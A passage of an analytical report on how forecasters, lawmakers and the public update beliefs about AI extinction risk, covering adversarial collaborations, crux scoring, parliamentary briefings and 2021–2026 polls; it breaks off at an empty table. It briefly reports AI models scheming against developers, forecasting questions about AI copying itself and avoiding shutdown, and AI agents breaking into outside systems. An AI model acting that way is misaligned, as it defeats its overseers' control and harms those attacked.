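Nearly all the change in percentage points came from the concerned group, but the two groups' medians moved by similar amounts in odds. The sceptics' odds rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, leaving them about 200 times apart. Eighty hours of exposure did not produce a general move towards concern among the sceptics. Their mean estimate fell, and while five of them raised their estimates because of something they had learned or reconsidered, four lowered theirs.

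The project's definition of catastrophe was also narrower than most. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a future in which many people live comfortably under the permanent control of AI. One concerned participant lowered their estimate without becoming more optimistic, because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe as the project defined it.

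Both groups could explain the other side's case. In a survey at the end, the sceptics correctly listed the concerned group's reasons, including the difficulty of making AI safe, the speed of progress, and the incentives that push companies to be careless. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they didn't understand each other, which seems fair. They admit that understanding may go deeper than being able to write a good summary.

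Experts in other fields can be stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% gave a complicated answer. The institute's team seems to have become less hopeful about the method. The subtitle of its first report referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while that of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, mentions only its "limits".

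### Why they stayed apart

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed one argument missing from the sceptics' summaries. Both groups had multiplied probabilities, the concerned group for the many things it said must go right for humanity to survive and the sceptics for the many things they said must go wrong for it to die out.

Risk estimates depend heavily on whether a forecaster assumes that extinction or survival requires a series of events. Suppose extinction requires five events, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The risk is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which was the sceptics' median. Now suppose survival requires five events, each with a 95% chance. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the risk is 23%, close to the concerned group's figure. Neither set of numbers looks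 extreme. The two groups disagree about which outcome the world reaches by default, and listing more steps won't resolve that.

The groups' starting assumptions came from different views of history. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics were also reluctant to put much weight on theoretical arguments with several steps.

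Discussing this reluctance, one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relies on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that this was probably true but didn't make long arguments more reliable. This reader thought that when such an argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough. The reader added that people in AI safety also have more to lose by changing their minds, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right. However, people would also have needed a long argument to predict the unprecedented events that did happen.

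Expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain little of the disagreement about risk between the sceptics and the concerned group. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They differed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

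The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%. Several sceptics also thought that even a 1% risk this century was far too high. A legislator who heard only that the groups' estimates differed by a factor of 200 might not realise that some members of both wanted action.

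### How to score a crux

The participants also had to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best few dozen. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty its answer would be expected to remove. For an estimate p, the uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

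This is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. Take their example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the value of the answer to her is:

H(0.20) − [0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157)] ≈ 0.217 − 0.213 ≈ 0.0045

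That is about 2% of her uncertainty, which would still have made this one of the better questions in the project. By contrast, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* gives the example of Eve, a sceptic at 3%, who was asked about severe cyberattacks that use AI. She thought them 15% likely but would have stayed at 3% if they happened, so the question would not have reduced her uncertainty.

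A second score measures whether the answer to a question would bring two people's views closer together. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, answered as follows.

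| | Estimate now | Chance of a yes | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They are 22.7 points apart now. A yes would leave them about 30.3 points apart and a no about 19.2. Averaging their odds of a yes (with a geometric mean) gives a probability of 22.2%, so the gap they should expect is:

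0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Learning the answer to the best question found would therefore narrow the gap by about one point. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 1.2 points, apparently because they apply a percentage from a logarithmic version of the score.) The gap would narrow mainly because Yael would become less worried if nothing alarming were found, while Blake's view would hardly change either way.

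Other sceptics would have changed their estimates more. A yes answer would have raised their median estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought a yes only 1% likely. Someone with a very low estimate can't expect to change it much without being inconsistent. For example, anyone who sees a 20% chance of their estimate rising to 1% should already have an estimate of at least 0.2%, rather than 0.1%.

Sceptics generally said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour rather than more theory. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023. It does not necessarily count as a yes, because the question requires an evaluator to find all three abilities. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show whether they respond as they said they would.

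For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned group's median would drop from 25% to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers (including Nate Soares, the speaker at Harvard) halved their estimates. The same news would not change the median sceptic's estimate. Sceptics would go to 1% if the median superforecaster reached 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason these questions mattered so much is that people expect those whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only in response to important new information. That is sensible for an individual, but a group can stay wrong for a long time if all its members wait for each other to change their minds.

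### What moved the people who moved

Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Only one clearly cited a general argument about the risk, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Three cited the world's response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention.

One of the three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public awareness culminating in a statement by most of the field's leading figures. This was presumably the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, which appeared the day before the project ended. Another went from 21% to 18% after concluding that the European Union and the United States would probably adopt some useful regulation. A warning can lower the risk estimates of people who already believe it, because they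 expect others to act on it. Falling estimates in a survey of experts might therefore reflect hope about governments rather than doubts about the danger.

Advances in AI have also changed experts' timelines. AI Impacts, which ran the earlier polls about short arguments, also surveys thousands of researchers who publish at NeurIPS. Field reports that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed these researchers' view of progress towards human-level AI. He cites a median forecast of 2061 for AI that exceeds human performance, but warns that survey results may be out of date within a few years and that answers depend on how the survey defines such AI.

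The same surveys ask about risk separately. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. The median in 2023 was 5%, so researchers disagree widely about the risk. A researcher who moves her forecast for human-level AI from 2061 to 2035 expects less time to prepare, which is a reason to raise her risk estimate. But she could leave the estimate unchanged if she thinks that engineers will keep such systems under control or that governments will step in.

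## Lawmakers and officials

Several forecasters became less worried about AI because they expected governments to act. Whether governments act depends on legislators and officials, most of whom have never had even one hour to study the subject, let alone eighty. They can make their opinions into enforceable rules, so campaigners and companies compete for their attention. Nobody seems to have asked a group of legislators for their risk estimates before and after a briefing, so the evidence consists of links they clicked, survey answers, statements they signed, and the recollections of people who met with them.

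### What 7,300 offices clicked on

The best-designed study, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), measured one of the least demanding outcomes. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to run a field experiment on more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. They sent each office one of six emails at random, with an invitation to a webinar about AI for state legislators.

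Some offices got a story, such as one about Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others got expert information with a fact sheet. Both the story and the expert information came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics and society. The control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

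An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control group, and expert information by 28%. Schiff and Schiff considered the difference too small to call either approach better.

These are relative increases, so their practical effect depends on the share of control offices that engaged, which neither the study's abstract nor the Schiffs' own summary gives. If 3% of control offices engaged, stories raised the figure to about 4%, and if 30% did, stories raised it to about 40%. The lower figure seems likelier for a mass email. If the groups were equal in size, about 2,400 offices received a story, and a rise from 3% to 4% would mean about 24 more offices engaging nationwide.

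The emails about ethics did as well as those about competition. Offices engaged more in states whose legislatures had more resources and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the fewest staff probably need the information most and are the hardest for campaigners to reach.

Their summary describes stories as "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but the experiment didn't measure persuasion. A staff member might click because the email annoyed her, or because her boss has to give a speech on facial recognition. The control group's link also led to an organisation's website, which is less enticing than the story of a man the police arrested by mistake. Part of the 34% may therefore reflect the link rather than greater interest in AI policy.

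A message can attract lawmakers' attention and still reduce their support. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. A campaign that chose its emails by click rate could therefore choose one that loses it votes.

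### When a briefing changes a position

Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring whether legislators change their minds, though not about AI. He worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and met about 75 legislators. He told the Niskanen Center that he had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random to discuss with each legislator. The other twelve served as the comparison. This design compares legislators with themselves, so the comparison isn't biased by the fact that those who agree to meetings are unusual.

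Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, examined which bills legislators co-sponsored after being briefed on them. Briefings increased support on average, apparently by reducing legislators' uncertainty about what a bill would do. The effect was greatest on bills that fitted a legislator's existing ideology. Legislators also took cues from trusted colleagues, which determined far more of their positions than earlier research had suggested. A briefing and a colleague's cue had more effect together than they would have had separately.

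If the same is true of AI, a briefing on extinction risk should win over lawmakers who already favour regulating technology companies and have less effect on those who don't. That would fit Roniger's experiment, in which Republicans saw higher risks from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. The first few supporters in a legislature would also be unusually valuable, because their colleagues might follow them without hearing the argument.

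However, the legislators in Zelizer's study were deciding on ordinary bills, and mostly lacked information about what the bills said. Uncertainty about AI existential risk is harder to remove because the experts who would brief lawmakers disagree.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The officials served counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Both surveys asked the same questions, and ChatGPT came out between them.

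| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The rise in support for regulation is far too large to be sampling error. A change in the sample's party mix can't explain it either, because the share of Republicans, who are less favourable to regulation, rose from 55% in the first sample to 59% in the second. Support appears to have risen more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant.

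Officials' views on what regulation should do changed much less. None of the fifteen specific policies in the survey, such as bias checks on hiring software, gained significantly more support. Each official saw only five of them, which left about 170 answers per policy each year, so the survey could have missed a moderate rise in support.

In their main analysis, which counts people who said they didn't know as neutral, Hatz and colleagues also found no significant change in what officials expected AI to do between 2025 and 2050. When they instead estimated what those people would have answered, officials in 2023 were significantly more pessimistic about misinformation, the economy and American democracy. None of the questions were about extinction or loss of control, so the survey can't show whether officials came to fear either.

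Across both surveys, 52% of officials said they didn't know enough to make decisions about AI in their jobs, while 30% said they did. Most also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Officials apparently wanted AI regulated before they felt they understood it, which isn't unreasonable, since people can want a chemical plant inspected without knowing any chemistry.

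The two surveys can't show that any particular official changed their mind, because they used different samples. An 18-point rise could mean that 18% of officials came to support regulation and nobody stopped supporting it, or that 30% came to support it and 12% stopped. Some officials will also have left office and been replaced by people with different views. Others may have answered the second survey because AI was in the news and they had something to say about it.

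The surveys also cannot isolate ChatGPT as the cause. GPT-4 came out before the second survey, and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction while officials were still answering. Comparing answers from before and after the statement would be a crude but interesting test of whether it had any effect.

The surveys did include a small experiment. Before asking about AI's effects until 2100, Hatz and colleagues asked a random selection of officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive then. These officials answered 0.12 points more positively on a five-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain. The prompt contained no facts about AI, so the result is only weak evidence about how briefings affect officials. It suggests that asking officials to think about the long term isn't enough to make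 them more worried.

### Forty-five minutes with a parliamentarian

The best accounts of actual briefings come from the people who give them. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent extinction from superintelligence. Just over a third were in the House of Commons, about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

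In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes how she runs a 45-minute briefing. She shows lawmakers the Center for AI Safety's statement and its list of signatories, explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and points out the heads of the main AI companies. Then she asks what could be worrying these people. She avoids opening with her own claim that AI could cause extinction, because lawmakers would expect her to prove it and she lacks the authority.

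She answers that engineers train AI systems without really understanding how they work, and that companies are turning these systems from tools into agents that can act on their own. As evidence, she can cite an experiment by the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which AI models schemed against their developers' intentions, or a speech in which Britain's technology secretary warned about losing control of advanced AI. She also brings newspaper articles and a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87% of people wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

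The case for regulation rests on an analogy with other industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge will hold, and drug companies have to test their medicines, so AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe. García Martínez notes that an opponent must either reject the standards in those industries or deny that AI is similar enough. The second reply is more promising, because engineers know how bridges fail and what to test, while nobody has an agreed test that would show a superintelligence to be safe. Her side can answer that this is a reason not to build one. But a rule that no company could satisfy is a ban, and lawmakers who accept the analogy may not realise that they are agreeing to a ban.

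García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple jobs such as help with a speech. Members of the Commons typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. Several parliamentarians and their staff told her that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

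Lawmakers welcomed the chance to ask basic questions, but some also raised objections. Some suspected that executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that independent scientists give the same warnings, and that some employees gave up millions of dollars in shares to speak. This is a good reply to the charge of bad motives, though sincere people can still be wrong. One parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop any project that was too risky. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, which shows that a board could fail but not how likely that is.

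Others were defeatist, saying that governments hadn't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. Many had never seen AI do anything impressive. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes" and that the recipes weren't very good.

At the end, the briefers asked for public support. One in three of the lawmakers they met agreed to back ControlAI's campaign, which meant acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told García Martínez at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

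### Larger totals

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* states that the organisation briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in just over a year, and that more than 110 UK lawmakers recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. It also credits the organisation's work with leading to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

Dividing 110 by 200 does not give the share of people who accept the case after hearing it. The 110 are all British lawmakers, while the 200 may include people in other countries. Some supporters may also have signed because a colleague asked them to, without attending a briefing. The UK's legislatures have well over 1,500 members, so the 110 supporters are a substantial group but fewer than one in ten of the total.

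In the United States, ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, a figure that counts members and staff equally. The organisation has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. These messages show that some constituents cared enough to write, or at least to fill in a form, but not that anyone in Congress changed their mind.

ControlAI's request has also become more demanding. In 2025 its British supporters called for targeted regulation, but it now asks American lawmakers to support a global ban on developing superintelligence. Someone who signed the first might well refuse the second, so the results of the two campaigns aren't comparable.

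### Concern without plans

An earlier account from Washington is less upbeat. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. Most of the staffers were legislative assistants or correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director.

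Few of them laughed at the idea of extinction, though Orpheus had expected them to. Many were eager to learn what a large language model was or how many companies were building the most advanced AI. They also asked how to deal with deepfakes and how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many wanted to see a draft bill, but Orpheus hadn't brought one.

Many staff seemed genuinely concerned about extinction but had no plans to do anything about it. They were glad someone else was working on the problem. About 10% of offices were thinking of introducing legislation on AI or playing a central part in someone else's. Orpheus counted about four people who both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help pass a law, which would be 6–8% of the meetings.

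Orpheus thinks the main effect was that some offices gave AI risk higher priority among what might be a hundred other issues. This modest claim is probably accurate.

In most meetings, Orpheus mentioned loss of control as one of several dangers, so those meetings did not test the argument about superintelligence on its own. The meetings also don't show that British parliamentarians are easier to persuade than American congressional staff, because García Martínez made a specific request of people who could grant it, whereas congressional staff can't commit their bosses to anything.

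### How much a signature shows

Both accounts come from advocates judging their own work. García Martínez and Orpheus each warn that their listeners are polite and unlikely to tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so they look for more tangible signs, such as introductions to colleagues. A public signature is better evidence than agreement in a meeting because anyone can check it, but it doesn't show what the person thought beforehand.

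Lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are likely to be more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, then found that emailing strangers worked better than she had expected. Those emails and her relentless follow-ups probably brought in a wider range of people, but her one-in-three figure still excludes those who never answered.

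Parliamentarians may also sign for reasons that have little to do with the argument. During a briefing, they learn that famous scientists are worried, newspapers are covering the subject and voters want regulation. Any of these could be enough to persuade a politician to sign, even one who doesn't follow the reasoning about how AI systems learn. García Martínez says she wants lawmakers to be able to explain the issue in their own words. Asking them to do so a month after the briefing would be a useful test.

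Lawmakers sometimes support things they haven't examined. Zelizer recalls that in 1971 the Texas House of Representatives unanimously passed a resolution praising Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control and applied psychology". A member had proposed it as a prank on his colleagues. Lawmakers presumably read a statement about human extinction more closely, but it too is easy to support when no law follows from it.

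ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings without holding extra meetings. It could ask a random half of the people it briefs to sign before the briefing and the other half to sign afterwards. If 12 out of 35 signed afterwards and only 2 out of 35 signed beforehand, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. If 10 out of 35 signed beforehand, most of the supporters would have been people who already agreed or who agree to most polite requests.

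### Congress in 2026

On 16 April 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met AI executives, academics and companies that use AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reposted by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a discussion that quickly turned to members' fears. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

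Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund research into its safety. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress ignored the national security problems. So the members heard at least some disagreement, unlike ControlAI's visitors.

Most of their worries were about risks other than extinction. They asked about government workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, pornographic images of real people, the energy AI uses, and military systems that might refuse to fire. Dave Min feared a revolution if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects. Eric Burlison was enthusiastic and wanted to know how districts could attract AI companies. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, saw great benefits in AI but had no faith that Congress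 would adopt sensible safeguards.

Many members were also anxious about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because of its apparent ability to hack major institutions. They had evidently heard about it before the roundtable, so the experts there did not cause that concern.

By September, members of Congress had moved from voicing fears to planning laws. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes talks on a safety bill between the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. People with knowledge of the talks told the news outlet Semafor that the main reason for them was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction.

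Senator Bernie Sanders reportedly planned a much stronger bill that would ban AI companies from developing superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. He also arranged a closed briefing for members of both parties. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Hinton and Tegmark had publicly warned about human extinction from AI, so the briefing was less balanced than the April roundtable.

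Both bills were still only planned when LaCasse wrote, about two months before the midterm elections, and LaCasse thought the chance of passing any safety law before the elections might be remote. A planned bill is evidence of its sponsor's priorities, but not of how many colleagues would vote for it.

### Briefings, incidents or voters?

Lawmakers' responses are easiest to trace when they follow a specific incident. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about a planned investigation of the Hugging Face attack and asked the company 16 questions. The attack prompted this response, but it may not have changed lawmakers' beliefs, since an incident also gives people who already distrust AI companies an occasion to act.

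Coxon's resignation was different because it was an action by the person giving the warning, not new information about what AI can do. His warning is harder than Hubinger's to dismiss as marketing for Anthropic, because he had just left the company. The reported effect on the senators fits the idea that lawmakers listen most to people who have nothing to gain. García Martínez already used resignations from AI companies as an argument in her briefings. But the account of this effect comes from unnamed sources close to the negotiations, who may have preferred it to a less flattering explanation.

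Representative Ted Lieu, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, responded to the resignation by repeating his call for a "kill switch" in federal law. He held this view before the resignation.

Voters may also influence lawmakers. Bill Foster, a Democrat who is pushing for a select committee on AI, said AI was consistently among the top issues when he talked to people at home. Politicians have an obvious reason to say this, particularly in an election year, but research on other subjects also suggests that voters influence lawmakers. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to constituents and national politicians, and most of all to politically active supporters of their own party. If this applies to Congress, a small number of alarmed activists could influence members more than a mild shift in the polls.

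The influence of briefings is the hardest to detect. Sanders was already calling AI extraordinarily dangerous when he invited his colleagues, so his concern prompted the briefing, though it might have changed the views of those who came. Earlier meetings may also have given members and their staff enough background to understand the Hugging Face attack when it happened. Zelizer's finding that repeated messages affect legislators makes this believable, but nobody has shown it for AI.

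Companies were lobbying at the same time. On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass basic safety legislation. A member of Congress who thinks the idea of AI causing extinction is absurd could still support a bill because voters want it and the industry has asked for it.

A resignation, an investigation, an approaching election and OpenAI's emails all came within about a week, so no observer could tell which of them influenced a particular senator. The list of co-sponsors on an eventual bill would help a little, especially if researchers knew which members had attended a briefing and what they had said about AI beforehand. But the members who chose to attend would probably have been the most likely to co-sponsor it anyway.

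## Public opinion over time

Pollsters found widespread worry about AI three years before the Hugging Face attack, though Bill Foster may well be right that voters keep raising AI with him. Americans became much more concerned in 2023. Whether their concern has grown since then depends on the question and on who is answering it.

### The jump in 2023

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked six times how people feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the survey dates and results.

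| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between December 2022 and August 2023. Answers in the December survey, taken about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, had barely changed since 2021. Over the next seven months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Pew didn't ask again until after all of this had happened, so its figures can't show which of these events affected opinion.

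Public worry about AI predates the Center's statement. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a poll, published 13 days before the statement, in which 61% of respondents believed that AI could threaten civilisation.

The share of U.S. adults who told Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023, because two large changes by age cancel out. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that this share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among people under 30. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell in every survey, from 59% to 47%. The rise among young adults has made headlines, but the fall in the older group is nearly as large.

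Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents chose more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The eight-point rise after 2025 returned the share to about its 2023 level, so the apparent trend depends on the starting year.

YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In 2023, it found that 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned, 19% very and 27% somewhat. The total had fallen to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, but YouGov (2025) found that it had risen again after March 2025. Concern about extinction therefore hasn't risen steadily with the abilities of AI systems, since it fell between 2023 and late 2024, when those abilities were improving quickly.

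### Who thinks of AI unprompted?

The Existential Risk Observatory instead measures whether people think of AI when asked about human extinction. It asks them to name the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, a question similar to the one in its study of videos and articles. It counts anyone who names AI as aware of AI existential risk. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't.

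Awareness by this measure was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The latest figure, from after the summer of 2026, is 34% (Existential Risk Observatory, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*).

The 24% figure doesn't mean much, as Otto admitted when he reported it. Some participants gave answers that were unserious or contradicted themselves. The coding also has little to do with how dangerous people think AI is. Participants count as aware if they rank AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, even if they consider any extinction extremely improbable. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone counts as unaware if they think nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are likelier.

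The participants also come from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies for money, and they may think about AI more than most Americans do. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a rough check. In August 2025, it showed 1,128 adult citizens a list of possible causes of extinction and let them pick up to three. Only 16% picked robots or AI, even though the list reminded them of it, while the Observatory got 24% four months later with no reminder. (YouGov's list also included a zombie apocalypse, which 3% chose, so it had some unserious participants too.)

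The trend is more reliable because most of these faults affect every survey in the series, so they largely cancel out in the difference between two results. Changes in people's vocabulary may be an exception. Someone who wrote "technology" in 2022 might write "AI" today and mean the same thing, but the Observatory would count that person as newly aware.

If each survey had 300 participants, the rise from 24% to 34% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Awareness in this group probably rose by between 3 and 17 points.

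The Observatory's title also claims that the curve is steepening, which is much less certain. Awareness rose by 9 points in the 20 months to December 2025, or just under half a point a month, and then by roughly one point a month. But with so few participants, the recent rate could be anything from about 0.3 to nearly 2 points a month. If the December 2025 result was slightly low by chance, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast. The Observatory calls the acceleration more speculative than the rise.

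### Why 73%, 63% and 33% can all be right

In the autumn of 2026, three polls gave very different impressions of how many Americans fear that AI will end humanity.

| Poll | Dates and sample | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults online | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September, US adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
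| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high |

The headline figures in these three polls differ mostly because they count different answers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 73% by combining people who are very concerned with those who are somewhat concerned. The Politico figures in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) add up to 63% only if they include people who saw a moderate risk. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) counts only those who saw a high risk. If only the strongest answers are counted, the results are similar, with 38% very concerned (Quinnipiac), 37% seeing a significant risk or near certainty (Politico), and 33% seeing a high risk (ABC News). This match is partly luck,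 since the questions differ.

The questions also measure different things. Quinnipiac asked about concern, in wording that used both "could" and "potentially", while the ABC poll asked about the size of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully say she is very concerned, but she should not call the risk high.

Far more people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) than a high risk of extinction. People may rate the risk of extinction lower when they compare it with hacking, which AI systems had already done, than when they consider it alone.

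News reports can further blur the differences between poll answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said that about two-thirds of respondents in the Politico poll warned of "moderate risk". Only 26% chose that answer, and more people chose a higher level of risk. The Taiwanese report *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, from UDN, says that the third of respondents cited from the ABC poll saw a high or very high risk, which suggests that the American reports had merged two answers.

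The 17% who told Politico that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are hard to take literally. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from the end of May and the start of June. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Most of the voters who named AI therefore did not think it was likely to cause extinction.

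Jain's title overstates the case, because voters can care about a problem that isn't in their top two, or leave it out because they doubt that any politician would fix it. Still, answering a question about extinction doesn't commit people to anything, and many who give a frightening answer don't seem to vote as if they believed it.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys for Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and statistics on global problems. Roser left out every poll that used a panel anyone can join, because such panels can badly inflate extreme answers. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked the same question of people it had recruited at random, only 3% agreed. Roser's rule would also exclude YouGov's tracker and the Observatory's surveys.

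All five surveys found more people negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer. Only 9% were positive in each of the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered one. Without a middle answer, 34% in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll said AI would do more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 42% in the ABC poll called AI good for society.

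### Before and after the break-ins

Gallup finished its 2026 survey in May and Pew in June, so neither can show whether people changed their minds after AI agents broke into outside systems that summer. Three other survey series have results from both before and after the break-ins.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
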